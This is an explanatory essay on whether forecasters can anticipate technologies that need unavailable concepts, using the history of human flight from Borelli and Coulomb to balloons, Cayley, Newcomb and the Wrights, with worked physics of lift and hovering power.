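# Can forecasters anticipate technologies that need concepts not yet available? The flight argument and its limits

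## What does it mean to foresee a technology whose concept does not yet exist?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and methods will be available, when, and how well they will work. Governments began doing this systematically after the Second World War. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) traces the modern form to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The RAND Corporation, which the Air Force relied on for such research, later developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and see an anonymous summary of one another's answers between rounds.

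The US defence department and intelligence agencies, which sponsored the National Research Council's study, wanted warning of new technologies ten to twenty years ahead because research and buying equipment take years. Some of the technologies that matter over that span may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, but planners still have to decide how much money and attention to reserve for them.

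Most forecasts concern things people can already describe, such as a faster aircraft or a cheaper solar cell. A technology that rests on an idea nobody has yet had is harder to forecast. This difficulty matters most for transformative technologies, which change the way much of society works, as steam power and electricity did. The standard example of the difficulty is human flight.

### The flight argument

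In the seventeenth century the Italian physiologist Giovanni Alfonso Borelli concluded that the human body is too heavy, and its muscles too weak, for people to fly "by their own strength". On Verticality's blog post about his work takes its title from his verdict, *It is impossible that men should be able to fly craftily*. In 1780 the physicist Charles Augustin de Coulomb delivered a paper on aerial navigation to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, with the support of two eminent mathematicians, Gaspard Monge and the Marquis de Condorcet. Coulomb's claim was much broader than Borelli's. In *The Balloon Era*, the aviation historian Rénald Fortier (2004) quotes him as saying that "no endeavour by man to rise into the air can succeed". This was disproved by 21 November 1783, when two men flew across Paris in a hot-air balloon.

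The argument that people build on this history can be reconstructed as five premises and a conclusion:

1. By about 1780 leading students of mechanics and anatomy had concluded that human muscle is too weak to lift a person into the air and hold him there.
2. They were right about muscle.
3. People flew all the same, by balloon from 1783 and by aeroplane from 1903, in machines that did not depend on muscle to stay up.
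4. The experts missed these machines because the machines depended on ideas that the experts did not have.
5. Experts today are in the same position. They judge what is possible with the ideas of their own time, and they cannot list the ideas they lack.

An expert who declares something impossible today may be right that every method he has considered would fail, and still be wrong that no one will do it.

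Premises 1 to 3 are part of the historical record. Premise 4 is an explanation. It can mean that the experts had not thought of the machines or, more strongly, that nobody in their position could have. Premise 5 generalizes from one episode to expertise as a whole.

Borelli and Coulomb each gave an *impossibility verdict*, meaning an expert's claim that something cannot be done, based on a law of nature together with assumptions about design and resources. Borelli assumed that the flier must supply the power. On the flight argument's account, he could be right about the mechanics of the body and his readers could still go wrong, if they took his verdict on muscle-powered flight as a verdict on all flight.

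### Two lessons that people draw from it

The conclusion is qualified by a "may", but people often draw stronger lessons from the story. Some conclude that experts deserve little trust when they say something cannot be done. Others conclude that no long-range technology forecast, hopeful or gloomy, deserves much trust.

The popular lesson from flight is the one about denials. *Historical Perspective*, an essay on a website about Bessler's wheel, an eighteenth-century machine that its inventor claimed could run forever, begins with the "sensible people" who were sure in 1900 that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. It then cites the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against the flying machine from the physics of scale. Benedict Evans, in *Not even wrong*, objects to this use of history. Many things that looked like useless toys stayed useless, so he thinks "people always say that" has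 no more predictive value than "that doesn't work". He asks both sides for a theory of why the thing will or will not improve.

In Joe Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle, because future knowledge will affect it and nobody can predict future knowledge.

A denial that a technology is possible is itself a forecast, so anyone who distrusts all long-range forecasts must distrust both denials and inventors' promises of success. An enthusiast who cites flight against his critics wants to distrust only the denials. To justify this, he must assume that the ideas people lack are more likely to open possibilities than to close them. New knowledge can do either. Nineteenth-century thermodynamics, for example, gave physicists a much firmer reason to reject perpetual motion than they had in Bessler's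 day.

Both attitudes appear in a current dispute about artificial intelligence, though neither side appeals to flight. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within two to ten years, and to become so capable that its opponents' calculations of what AI cannot do will no longer matter. The opponents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, decline to look so far ahead. They write, in a passage the AI Futures Project quotes, that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution it would have been "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". The AI Futures Project bases its case on more than distrust of experts. It also publishes forecasts with dates, which a strict believer in the lesson about forecasts would dismiss along with the denials.

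### Aim, principle and design

To say that the experts of 1780 "lacked the concept" of a flying machine is vague, because a technology involves several ideas and a person can have some of them without the others. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, supplies the distinctions. He treats a technology as a means to some purpose. It works by a principle, which is the idea of putting a natural effect to use, and it consists of parts that function together in a working architecture. In simpler words, a forecaster may lack any of these:

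- the *aim*: what the technology is to do;
- the *principle*: the natural effect it is to use;
- the *design*: a workable way to build it.

Arthur calls a technology "radically novel" only if it serves its purpose by a principle new to that purpose. By this standard, James Watt's steam engine was an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, however large its economic effect. The jet engine was an invention because it replaced the piston and propeller with a different way of producing thrust. The flight argument is about inventions in this sense.

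A principle can be missing because nobody has discovered the effect, or because people know the effect but nobody has seen a use for it. Arthur illustrates the difference with air pressure, which falls with altitude whether or not anyone cares, though someone had to think of using that fall to measure height. Penicillin fits the distinction less neatly. John Tyndall noticed in 1876 that a mould could stop bacteria from growing, and André Gratia noticed it again in the 1920s. Unlike them, Alexander Fleming, who saw the effect in 1928, stated a use for it and experimented towards a treatment. Developing a usable drug took another thirteen years and a team of biochemists at Oxford.

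Those thirteen years went into design, which often takes most of the labour. The idea behind the laser printer, to draw an image on a copier drum with a laser, was already in circulation when Gary Starkweather took it up. To print a page in a few seconds, he had to switch the beam on and off up to 50 million times a second. The laser was too heavy to swing back and forth across the drum, so he kept it still and moved the beam with a spinning many-sided mirror. The mirror's faces had to line up to within six arc-seconds, which was too expensive to machine, so he designed a lens to correct the error. Each of these solutions was a small invention with its own principle, which is why Arthur calls invention recursive. A forecaster who has the aim and the main principle may therefore still be missing ideas needed to solve the subproblems, and those gaps are harder to notice.

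The table sets out what people had in hand at three dates.

| Case | Aim | Principle | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, 1780 | Centuries old | Floating in air: yes. Fixed wings driven by an engine: no | None that worked |
| Nuclear energy, 1933 | Clear | The chain reaction, as an idea | None |
| X-ray imaging, 1894 | Played no part in the discovery | None: nobody knew of the rays | None |

The aim of flight goes back at least to the thirteenth century, when Roger Bacon wrote of flying machines, as The Fortnightly Review notes. The principle of the balloon was also older than Coulomb's paper. According to Scientific American's *Aerial Navigation*, a man named Lana tried in 1670 to make a hollow metal globe float by pumping out the air. He had an aim and a principle, but his design could not work, because the atmosphere would crush any globe thin enough to rise. The aeroplane was further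 off. Arthur names two base principles for powered flight, lift from fixed wings and propulsion by internal combustion, and regards both as known and accepted by 1900, which left the Wright brothers with problems of design.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction as a source of energy without any means of producing one. X-ray imaging began with the means, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered by accident in 1895. Within two months of his investigations, he circulated an article containing pictures of the bones in his wife's hand. How much is missing at a given date is a poor guide to how long the missing pieces will take to arrive. The X-ray row of the table is the emptiest of the three, but the wait was by far the shortest.

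### Unthought and unthinkable

An *unknown unknown* is a possibility a forecaster has not thought of, as opposed to one he has considered and left uncertain. The X-ray machine was an unknown unknown for a maker of medical instruments planning in 1894.

The *conceptual horizon* is the limit of what people at a given time can describe with the ideas they have. In his conversation with Walker, Deutsch gives the example of a 1900 forecast of energy production. It could not have included nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be used to produce energy.

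The flight story shows why we should distinguish unknown unknowns from technologies outside the conceptual horizon. Any member of the Academy in 1780 would have understood a description of a cloth bag full of hot air with a basket under it. If Coulomb had not thought of it, it was an unknown unknown for him, but it was still within the conceptual horizon of his time, whereas a nuclear reactor was not. On the weaker reading of premise 4, the experts overlooked something they could have described, and a wider search or a more inventive colleague might have helped them. On the stronger reading, no search would have helped because they lacked the concepts needed to describe the technology.

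A person can also mistake the limits of what he can imagine for the limits of what is possible. The physicist Ernst Mach held that atoms could not be real because the senses could not detect them. *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed*, in Science News, attributes his main failure to being unable to imagine any way of observing them. The microscopes that later produced images of atoms depended on quantum mechanics, which physicists had not yet worked out when Mach rejected atoms.

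### Four things to forecast

The National Research Council defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of diffusion of something useful. A forecaster may predict that a technology will exist, how it will work, when it will arrive, or what it will change, and can be right about one of these and quite wrong about another.

Someone can have good grounds for expecting a technology to exist with no idea of how it will work. The usual grounds are an *existence proof*, a natural or built example showing that a thing can be done. Birds are an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight, though they do not settle whether people can achieve it or by what means. Experts who call a technology impossible usually reason that because they can think of no method that would work, it will not exist. The flight argument is aimed at this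 inference.

Knowing how a technology works is little help in predicting what it will change. The US defence department built the satellite positioning system GPS for military purposes and fully understood how it worked. Yet according to the National Research Council, its creators never imagined many of its present uses, such as locating lost pets and managing fleets of trucks. In his talk with Walker, Deutsch takes the point further by imagining someone in 1900 who learned by magic that nuclear power was coming. That person might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air, because the world would burn much less coal and oil after about 1950. Deutsch says this prediction would have been wrong because an environmental movement turned people against nuclear energy, which the person could not have foreseen.

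Forecasts of "when", and often of "that", can include a probability, so we can check a forecaster's *calibration* over many cases. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy should occur. This check covers only events that somebody thought to name, so a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated for thirty years without ever mentioning the most important technology.

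## What did eighteenth-century science show about human flight?

The first two premises of the flight argument are that experts had ruled out muscle-powered flight by about 1780 and that they were right. Both are roughly true, but the experts' calculations supported a much narrower conclusion than the one they announced.

People had wanted to fly for centuries before anyone did calculations about it. The English friar Roger Bacon, in *In the Cloud*, an extract from a letter of about 1260, described a device in which a seated man turns a crank to make artificial wings beat like a bird's. He had not seen one and knew nobody who had, though he claimed to know a wise man who had worked out how to build it. In the same letter he mentioned a car that would move at enormous speed without the help of any living creature, but his flying machine still relied on human muscle.

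By the eighteenth century, educated people were debating what flight would do to society. *Thinking of Flying in the Eighteenth Century*, by the history blogger Beach Combing (2011), quotes a French dialogue of 1732 in which one speaker looks forward to sending merchandise by air and another expects winged robbers who could get into any house. Neither speaker knew how a flying machine would work, but the forecast of air cargo was correct.

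### The case against muscle

Borelli's 1680 book on the movement of animals contained a theory of how birds fly and an argument that people cannot do the same. In his theory, a wing acts as a wedge with a stiff front edge and a flexible rear. When the wing beats straight down, the rear bends upwards, and the slanting surface drives the bird forward. *La Navigation Aérienne*, an 1886 history of flight by the French aeronaut Gaston Tissandier, quotes the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, who called this the first correct idea of the mechanism. Borelli's argument against human flight was that the muscles that beat a bird's wings make up a large share of its weight, while a man's chest muscles make up very little of his.

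Some inventors already accepted part of this. Besnier, a locksmith who in 1678 built four wings worked by the hands and feet, claimed only that he could glide down from windows and roofs, because he lacked the force and speed to rise from the ground. The mathematician Paucton was more hopeful. In 1768 he proposed a chair with two screws, one to lift it and one to push it along, and a crank for the passenger to turn. He reasoned that a man is strong enough to overcome his own weight, so with a suitable machine he could climb on air as he climbs on something solid.

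This reasoning is flawed because air, unlike solid ground, gives way when pushed. A man on a ladder can hold himself up all day without doing any work in the physicist's sense. To stay up in the air, he must keep pushing fresh air downwards. That takes continuous power (the rate of doing work), and a person can supply very little.

In August 1781 Jean-Pierre Blanchard, who later became a famous balloonist, wrote to the *Journal de Paris* about a flying ship he was building near Saint-Germain-en-Laye. Its four wings, each ten feet long, formed a parasol twenty feet across. He answered people who said that a man was too heavy to fly by citing the condor, which according to the naturalist Buffon could carry off a young cow. Blanchard announced a public trial for May 1782 and then kept putting it off.

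All this publicity irritated the astronomer Jérôme Lalande, a member of the Academy of Sciences. In a letter to the *Journal* dated 23 May 1782, he wrote that it had been shown to be impossible "in every sense" for a man to rise or even hold himself up in the air. As evidence, he cited a paper that Coulomb had read to the Academy more than a year before. Coulomb had used measurements of the force men can exert to calculate that a flier would need wings of 12,000 to 15,000 feet, moving at three feet per second. Lalande concluded that only an ignorant man would attempt to fly.

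This last remark makes it uncertain who issued the sweeping verdict. The denial that Fortier credits to Coulomb ends in much the same way, by saying that only fools would try. The French version of the essay, in *Au temps des ballons* (Fortier, 2004), has *ignorants* where the English has "fools", and the sentence is very close to the one Lalande wrote in 1782. Lalande may have been repeating Coulomb, or later writers may have attributed Lalande's words to Coulomb. The calculation is more securely Coulomb's, and it concerns wings that a man moves with his own strength. The support of Monge and Condorcet also rests on Fortier's account, and Lalande mentions neither of them in the passages that Tissandier prints.

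Coulomb's figure of 12,000 to 15,000 feet makes much better sense as an area. Tissandier took it as a length and thought it a wild exaggeration. Read as an area, it means wings of about 1,270 to 1,580 square metres, moving at just under one metre per second. A common estimate of the air resistance on a flat surface moving broadside is half the air's density, times the surface's area, times the square of its speed. For Coulomb's figures this gives 740 to 920 newtons, which is the weight of a 75-kilogram man, alone or with some 20 kilograms of apparatus. If this reading is right, Coulomb had worked out how large the wings must be to support a man who moves them at a speed he might manage. The man would still have to produce 700 to 900 watts on every downstroke, which a strong person can do only briefly.

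### The power needed to hover

Modern theory offers an independent check. Suppose that a rotor or a pair of beating wings sweeps an area *A* and drives air of density *ρ* steadily down through it at speed *v*. The mass of air that passes through each second is *ρAv*. Below the wings the air goes on speeding up until it reaches 2*v*, so it gains momentum at the rate 2*ρAv*², and this equals the upward force on the machine. When the machine hovers, the force equals its weight *W*, which means that *v* = √(*W*/(2*ρA*)). The power is the force times the speed of the air at the wings:

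*P* = *Wv* = √(*W*³/(2*ρA*))

This is an ideal minimum, for air that moves evenly and straight down. Real wings need more.

A man of about 82 kilograms weighs 800 newtons. If he is fit enough to sustain 250 watts, the formula gives a required swept area of about 3,300 square metres. A single rotor of that area would be 65 metres across, and the calculation ignores the rotor's weight. The power required is inversely proportional to the square root of the area, so halving the power requires four times the area.

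| Machine | Swept area | Ideal power to hold up 800 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard's ship, as a disc 20 French feet across | 33 m² | 2,500 W |
| A disc with the smaller of Coulomb's areas | 1,270 m² | 410 W |
| A disc 65 metres across | 3,340 m² | 250 W |

Blanchard had about a tenth of the power he needed, even before counting the weight of the ship. Coulomb's estimate of the wing area needed holds up well. It was too small by a factor of two or three for a man working at 250 watts, so if anything he understated the difficulty. Nobody in 1782 could have built a wing of a thousand square metres light enough for a man to lift.

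In 1830 the engineer Claude-Louis Navier reached a similar verdict by comparing men with birds. He told the Academy that a hovering bird does enough work each second to raise its own body eight metres. A labourer who turns a crank for eight hours a day does only enough to raise his own body about nine centimetres a second, roughly a ninetieth as much. If he could store the whole day's work and use it all for flight, he would stay in the air for five minutes. Tissandier objected that Navier had not based his figures for birds on experiments, and that by the same reasoning seventeen swallows would do the work of a horse.

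The aviation writer Goupil observed a 420-gram pigeon that often fluttered about 70 centimetres above the ground at his feet, beating its wings six times a second. From the distance its wings travelled, he estimated that it did enough work each second to raise its body six metres. This is close to Navier's figure, but Goupil's conclusion was more careful. He wrote that a man cannot row through the air with wings or climb straight up by his own power, but could glide level in a good machine if he could get up to speed.

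### Newton's law and the moving wing

Goupil's condition about speed points to a gap in the earlier reasoning. A hovering machine can push down only the air it draws through its wings. A machine moving forward constantly meets new air, so it can get the same lift by pushing a larger mass of air down more slowly, which takes less energy. An aeroplane therefore needs far less power than a hovering machine of the same weight and span.

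Navier did not account for this effect. In his description of fast flight, as Tissandier summarises it, the bird's weight is negligible and the wings beat almost horizontally to push the bird forward against air resistance. He treated forward speed as extra work for the bird, when it could have provided lift.

A rule of physics also made the moving wing look hopeless. It follows from a model in Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687), where a fluid consists of separate particles that strike a body without affecting one another. Take a flat wing of area *S* that moves at speed *V* and tilts at an angle *α* to its path. Seen from the front, it blocks an area of only *S* sin *α*, so the mass of air that strikes it each second is *ρVS* sin *α*. Each particle loses the part of its speed that is perpendicular to the wing, which is *V* sin *α*. The force at right angles to the wing is the product of the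 two:

*F* = *ρV*²*S* sin² *α*

At small angles, the square of the sine is tiny. Suppose a machine roughly the size of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane has 50 square metres of wing and weighs 3,300 newtons with its pilot. If it flies at 13 metres per second with its wings tilted at 6 degrees, Newton's rule gives a lift of about 110 newtons, a thirtieth of the weight. To stay up at the same speed and angle, the machine would need almost 1,500 square metres of wing. It could instead tilt its wings to about 40 degrees, but the drag would then be more than four-fifths of the weight, and overcoming it would take about 36 kilowatts.

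Air at these speeds flows around the wing rather than striking it as separate particles, and its pressure falls over the top, which supplies much of the lift. In the modern theory of thin wings, the lift is about π*ρV*²*S* sin *α*, so it is proportional to the sine rather than to its square. At 6 degrees this is thirty times Newton's figure, or about 3,400 newtons for the machine above. The formula assumes an infinitely long wing. A real wing loses a quarter or more of this lift because air spills around the tips, but a slightly steeper angle or a curved surface makes up the loss.

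Newton's rule cannot explain the verdict of 1780, although some writers on aviation have blamed it for delaying the aeroplane. On the most natural reading of Lalande's figures, Coulomb's wings push squarely against the air. At a right angle the sine is one, and Newton's rule is wrong by less than a factor of two. A better law for small angles would have changed Coulomb's answer little.

There is also little sign that Newton's rule held back the people who were trying to fly. Tissandier describes Besnier's wings, Blanchard's ship and a "flying carriage" that a canon named Desforges built in 1772. He also describes how the Marquis de Bacqueville jumped from his Paris terrace in 1742 with wings attached and broke his thigh on a laundry boat in the Seine. None of these men seems to have calculated the resistance of the air. The rule could discourage only someone who had already thought of holding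 a wing at a small angle and driving it forward, as the English engineer George Cayley proposed from 1799.

Much of what Cayley needed was already familiar. A kite is a tilted surface, heavier than air, that the wind holds up. The United States Air Force Academy's *The Genesis of Flight* dates the first Western picture of one to 1326–27. Borelli had described the slanting action of a wing, and Paucton had proposed separate screws for lifting and propelling. Coulomb himself studied windmill sails, which are slanting surfaces in moving air. A member of the Academy of Sciences in 1780 could have understood a fixed wing if someone had described it to him, though he would have had no engine light enough to drive it.

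### What muscle turned out to be able to do

Muscle power also eventually proved sufficient for forward flight. The power needed for level flight is drag times speed. Suppose an aircraft and its pilot weigh 1,000 newtons together, and the wings are so long and slender that lift is thirty times the drag. The drag is then only about 33 newtons. Flying at seven metres per second takes about 230 watts, before losses in the propeller, which a trained cyclist can sustain for hours.

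In November 1961 Derek Piggott took off from level ground and flew a short distance in SUMPAC, a pedal-driven aeroplane that students at the University of Southampton built. In 1977 the cyclist Bryan Allen flew a figure of eight in the *Gossamer Condor*, a design by the American engineer Paul MacCready, and two years later Allen pedalled its successor across the English Channel. The Greek cyclist Kanellos Kanellopoulos flew about 115 kilometres from Crete to Santorini in 1988.

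Hovering for more than a few seconds took longer to achieve. In June 2013 Todd Reichert, pedalling a Canadian helicopter called *Atlas*, rose to just over three metres and stayed in the air for 64 seconds. *Atlas* had four rotors, each about 20 metres across, which together swept some 1,250 square metres. This is almost exactly the smaller of the areas that Coulomb had calculated, although his figure was for the surface of a wing rather than the area swept by rotors. Hovering close to the ground also reduced the power that the rotors needed.

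Taken literally, Borelli and Lalande were wrong about muscle too, since people have now taken off and stayed in the air by their own strength. The flights did not show that anyone could do this by flapping wings strapped to his arms, and the size of *Atlas* suggests that Coulomb judged the difficulty of hovering rather well. The flights also depended on carbon fibre and thin plastic film, which nobody had in 1780. With these materials, designers could build an aircraft that spanned about thirty metres but weighed only about half as much as its pilot. Borelli and Lalande were right in practice about what muscle could do for a builder with wood, silk and iron.

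### The balloon

The balloon that proved Lalande wrong in 1783 avoided the problem of power. Archimedes had shown in antiquity that a fluid pushes a body in it upward with a force equal to the weight of the fluid the body displaces. If a vessel and its contents weigh less than the air they displace, the vessel rises and stays up without anyone doing any work.

People had been applying this idea to flight for more than a century. Francesco Lana, the Jesuit whose metal globes could not have withstood the pressure of the atmosphere, explained in 1670 that nobody had thought an airship possible because nobody had supposed that a machine could be lighter than air. He described an experiment to show that a vessel weighs less when emptied of air. When the *Journal des sçavans* reported on Besnier's wings in 1678, it suggested adding something "very light and of great volume" to counterbalance the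 man's weight.

In 1755 another priest, Joseph Galien, proposed an enormous ship of waxed and tarred cloth, filled with thin air from high in the atmosphere. He reasoned correctly that a larger ship would be easier to float because it has less skin in proportion to its volume. But he wrongly assumed that the thin air would stay thin when he brought it down; the denser air outside would compress it.

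A working model may even have existed by 1709. One manuscript says the Brazilian priest Bartolomeu de Gusmão sent up a globe in front of the king of Portugal that year by setting fire to material inside or beneath it. Other accounts say he had wings, and Tissandier could not reconcile the accounts. The United States Air Force Academy lists a glider for that year, "possibly tested".

Lana and Galien lacked a light filling that would keep the vessel from collapsing. In 1766 Henry Cavendish isolated hydrogen, which he called "inflammable air", and showed that it was much lighter than common air. The Edinburgh chemist Joseph Black wrote in 1784 that he had seen almost at once that a thin enough bladder of the gas would rise, and had told his students so in 1767 or 1768. He was writing after balloons had flown, so he may have misremembered events in his own favour.

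Tiberius Cavallo's experiments are better evidence because he reported them before the first public balloon flight. He presented them to the Royal Society in London on 20 June 1782, four weeks after Lalande's letter. His best animal bladder, full of hydrogen, was still at least ten grains (about two-thirds of a gram) too heavy to float. He then made a cylinder of fine Chinese paper that should have risen with 25 grains to spare, but the gas leaked out through the pores, and only his soap bubbles rose. He had the aim and the principle, and needed only an airtight coating to complete a design.

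In France, Joseph Montgolfier ran a paper business with his family. According to Saclolo and Tou, in *Things Certain and Uncertain*, by 1777 he was learning from a cousin about Cavendish's and Joseph Priestley's work on gases. In 1782 he was looking at a picture of the siege of Gibraltar, which could not be entered by land or sea. In the story that Tissandier repeats, he wondered whether one might store the smoke that rises in a chimney and use its force to get in by air. A small taffeta box over burning paper rose to the ceiling. His brother Étienne helped him build larger ones, and on 4 June 1783 they flew a balloon in public at Annonay, in southern France.

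The *Journal de Paris* printed Montgolfier's calculation of the globe's lift. The globe displaced 2,156 pounds of air. The gas inside weighed 1,078 pounds and the globe itself 500, which left 578 pounds of lift. The method is right, but the figure for the gas looks like a guess. Halving the density of air by heat alone requires a temperature of about 300 degrees Celsius, which would damage a globe of cloth and paper.

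The first reports from Annonay did not identify the gas the brothers had used. The physicist Jacques Charles, who set out to repeat their flight in Paris, assumed it was hydrogen because he knew of no other gas lighter than air. Distillations' *Artificial Clouds and Inflammable Air* describes how Charles and two instrument makers, the Robert brothers, made hydrogen by pouring acid over iron filings in a barrel. They held it in rubber-coated silk, which solved the problem that had stopped Cavallo, and their balloon went up on 27 August. Less than three months after learning that a balloon had flown, Charles had built one that worked on a different principle.

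The first crewed flights took place before anyone had worked out the full theory of hot air. Charles formulated the law relating a gas's volume to its temperature four years later, in 1787. The inventors worked from the observation that hot air rises and a rough idea of how much lift to expect. Distillations reports that Benjamin Franklin, who watched several of the ascents, thought they might lead to discoveries "of which at present we have no Conception".

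### Which premises survive

Premise 1 is true of Borelli, Coulomb and Lalande, though the mathematician Paucton argued the opposite in 1768. Premise 2 needs qualifying, because the experts were right that nobody could fly by muscle power with the designs and materials of their day, but wrong to treat this as a fixed limit of the human body. No one disputes premise 3.

Premise 4 is the weakest, at least on its stronger reading, which says that nobody in Lalande's position could have thought of the balloon, which proved him wrong. Lana had published the balloon's principle in a successful book in 1670, and Cavallo was trying to make it work in London within weeks of Lalande's letter. Lalande may not have been thinking of balloons, since the newspapers were giving so much coverage to Blanchard's wings, but he could have found the idea in a library. He mistakenly claimed that a sound calculation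 about wings applied to every way of leaving the ground. A critic could have caught the mistake in 1782 by asking which methods Coulomb had examined.

The balloon therefore gives little support to premise 5, the claim that experts today cannot list the ideas they lack. The aeroplane is a harder case, because its wing could have been described in 1780 but it also needed an engine that nobody then knew how to build. Navier came close to saying so in 1830. He dismissed human flight as a fantasy for poets, but added that aerial navigation would have to wait for a new motor much lighter than any that existed.

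## Why did experts reject the aeroplane around 1900, and when is "impossible" a sound verdict?

The aeroplane is a better test of the flight argument than the balloon. By 1900 several people could build an engine light enough to drive a wing through the air, and engineers had been studying fixed wings for a century. Yet some eminent scientists called the flying machine hopeless, one of them eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. The stronger reading of premise 4 is true of these scientists if they lacked an idea that nobody then had, but if the ideas were already in print, the scientists made some other mistake.

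### What was in print by 1900

George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, took the main step in 1799. Earlier inventors had mostly copied birds, whose wings hold them up and drive them forward in the same stroke. Cayley separated the two jobs, with a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust. The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith, quoted in History of Information, thought this separation freed Cayley from the old preoccupation with flapping.

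In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), Cayley defined the whole problem as making a surface carry a given load by applying power against the resistance of the air. He whirled a board one foot square on the end of an arm and measured a resistance of one pound at about 23.6 feet per second. He set aside Newton's sine-squared rule because experiments at the French Academy contradicted it. At a tilt of six degrees, the measured resistance was four-tenths of that on a surface square to the flow, while Newton's rule gives about one-hundredth. These experiments were probably the trials in water that d'Alembert, Condorcet and Bossut published in 1777. If so, one of the men said to have backed Coulomb's paper had helped collect evidence against the rule.

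Cayley also weighed and measured birds. A rook carries about a pound on each square foot of wing and skims at about 34.5 feet per second. He concluded that a wing of 200 square feet would carry 200 pounds at 35 feet per second, and that a pull of about 21 pounds would keep it moving, which comes to 1.3 horsepower.

This was too hopeful. His figure of 21 pounds left out the air resistance of the body and frame, as he acknowledged. His own glider came down at about 18 degrees, so its drag was nearly a third of its weight, three times the share in his calculation. A machine that flew no better than the glider would have needed about four horsepower to carry 200 pounds, but the light steam engine he proposed would have given one horsepower and weighed about 160 pounds with an hour's fuel and water. He still expected families and their goods to travel by air soon, at 20 to 100 miles per hour.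 The speeds were reasonable, but his timing was about a century early.

Engines improved faster than wings did. In 1868 the Aeronautical Society in London gave John Stringfellow a prize for a steam engine that produced about one horsepower and weighed 13 pounds with its boiler. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, published the next year, treated the engine problem as nearly solved and named materials as the remaining obstacle. It concluded that man would not fly until someone found a substance as light, strong and stiff as a goose quill. The article also repeated Coulomb's estimate as a wing 12,789 feet long and about 192 feet broad. Somebody had probably garbled a figure in square feet, because a wing that size, moving at the speed Coulomb assumed, would have held up more than a hundred men.

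The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s, steering by swinging his body, before a crash killed him in 1896. Octave Chanute, an American railway engineer who profoundly influenced the Wrights, according to Today in Science History, published a survey of earlier attempts at flight in 1894. Two years later he tested a glider with two wings, one above the other, braced like a bridge. On 6 May 1896 Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, twice flew a steam-driven model over the Potomac, according to HistoryNet. The model weighed about 11 kilograms, and its longer flight covered about a kilometre.

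### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Simon Newcomb, the most famous American astronomer of his day, discussed the prospects for flight in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. He began with what future discoveries might allow. If physicists learned why matter gravitates, they might learn to control gravity, and people could then build ships that flew above the air. He wrote that the most profound philosopher could only say he did not know whether this was possible.

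He then asked whether invention could produce a flying machine without such a discovery. He knew that earlier philosophers had embarrassed themselves by calling things impossible, so he gave a general argument about progress instead of a plain no. He thought a wise man in 1801 imagining the coming century would have included the flying machine but missed the steamship, the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. He concluded that people do not get the inventions they long for. He compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

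Newcomb's history is doubtful, since John Fitch had run a passenger steamboat on the Delaware in 1790. His inference is weaker still, because even if most of the inventions that arrived were unexpected, it does not follow that expected inventions seldom arrive. To show that, he would have had to list the inventions people had hoped for, including the balloon, which had succeeded, and count how many arrived.

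Newcomb's engineering argument considered two ways of staying up: floating, or flying on moving wings. He allowed that someone might build a steerable balloon but doubted that it would pay, because it would need a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same weight. He used the square-cube law to argue against wings. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing surface by only four, so the smallest machine has the best chance. He predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

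Langley's model had already flown for a kilometre five years before. Newcomb's article does not mention it.

He was unusually exact about the metal he wanted, a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so the metal could weigh at most about 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre. Aluminium weighs 2,700, and manufacturers had been selling it cheaply for a decade. A thin sheet of aluminium is not stiff, but a wing does not have to be a stiff sheet. The wings of Chanute's glider were cloth over a wooden frame, and the glider got its stiffness from the struts and wires that held its two wings apart.

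Newcomb's remaining objection was that an engine failure would be fatal. A steamship with a broken engine floats until help arrives, but he thought a flying machine would fall "like a wounded bird". That may be true of a machine that stays up only while its engine moves its wings, but a machine with fixed wings can glide when its engine stops. Lilienthal had glided about two thousand times without an engine. His death showed that gliding was dangerous, but not that an engine failure must kill the pilot.

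Newcomb ended by warning readers not to infer from the many wonders we have seen that nothing is impossible. He wrote that progress in the twentieth century would run "along lines that no one can anticipate". This is close to premise 5 of the flight argument. Newcomb believed that people cannot list the ideas they lack, and he used this as a reason to expect no aeroplane.

### Where the square-cube argument fails

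The lift on a wing depends on its speed as well as its size. For a wing of area *S* moving at speed *V* through air of density *ρ*,

*L* = ½*CρV*²*S*

where *C* depends on the wing's shape and tilt. Suppose a builder enlarges every dimension of a machine *k* times. Its weight rises by *k*³ and its wing area by *k*². At the old speed the lift is too small by a factor of *k*. To restore it, *V*² must rise by a factor of *k*, so the machine must fly √*k* times as fast. A machine of twice the size needs 41 per cent more speed.

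Flying faster takes more power. If the shape is the same, drag stays roughly the same fraction of the weight, so it rises by *k*³. Power is drag times speed, so it rises by *k*³√*k*, and each kilogram of the larger machine needs √*k* times as much power. This makes larger machines harder to power, but it does not limit flying machines to the size of an insect.

Langley's machines provide a rough check. His full-sized 1903 machine weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, thirty times as much as his 1896 model. An exact enlargement of the model to that weight would be 3.1 times as long, fly 1.8 times as fast and need about 53 times the power. The model's engine produced about one horsepower, and the petrol engine that Charles Manly built for the full-sized machine produced 52.

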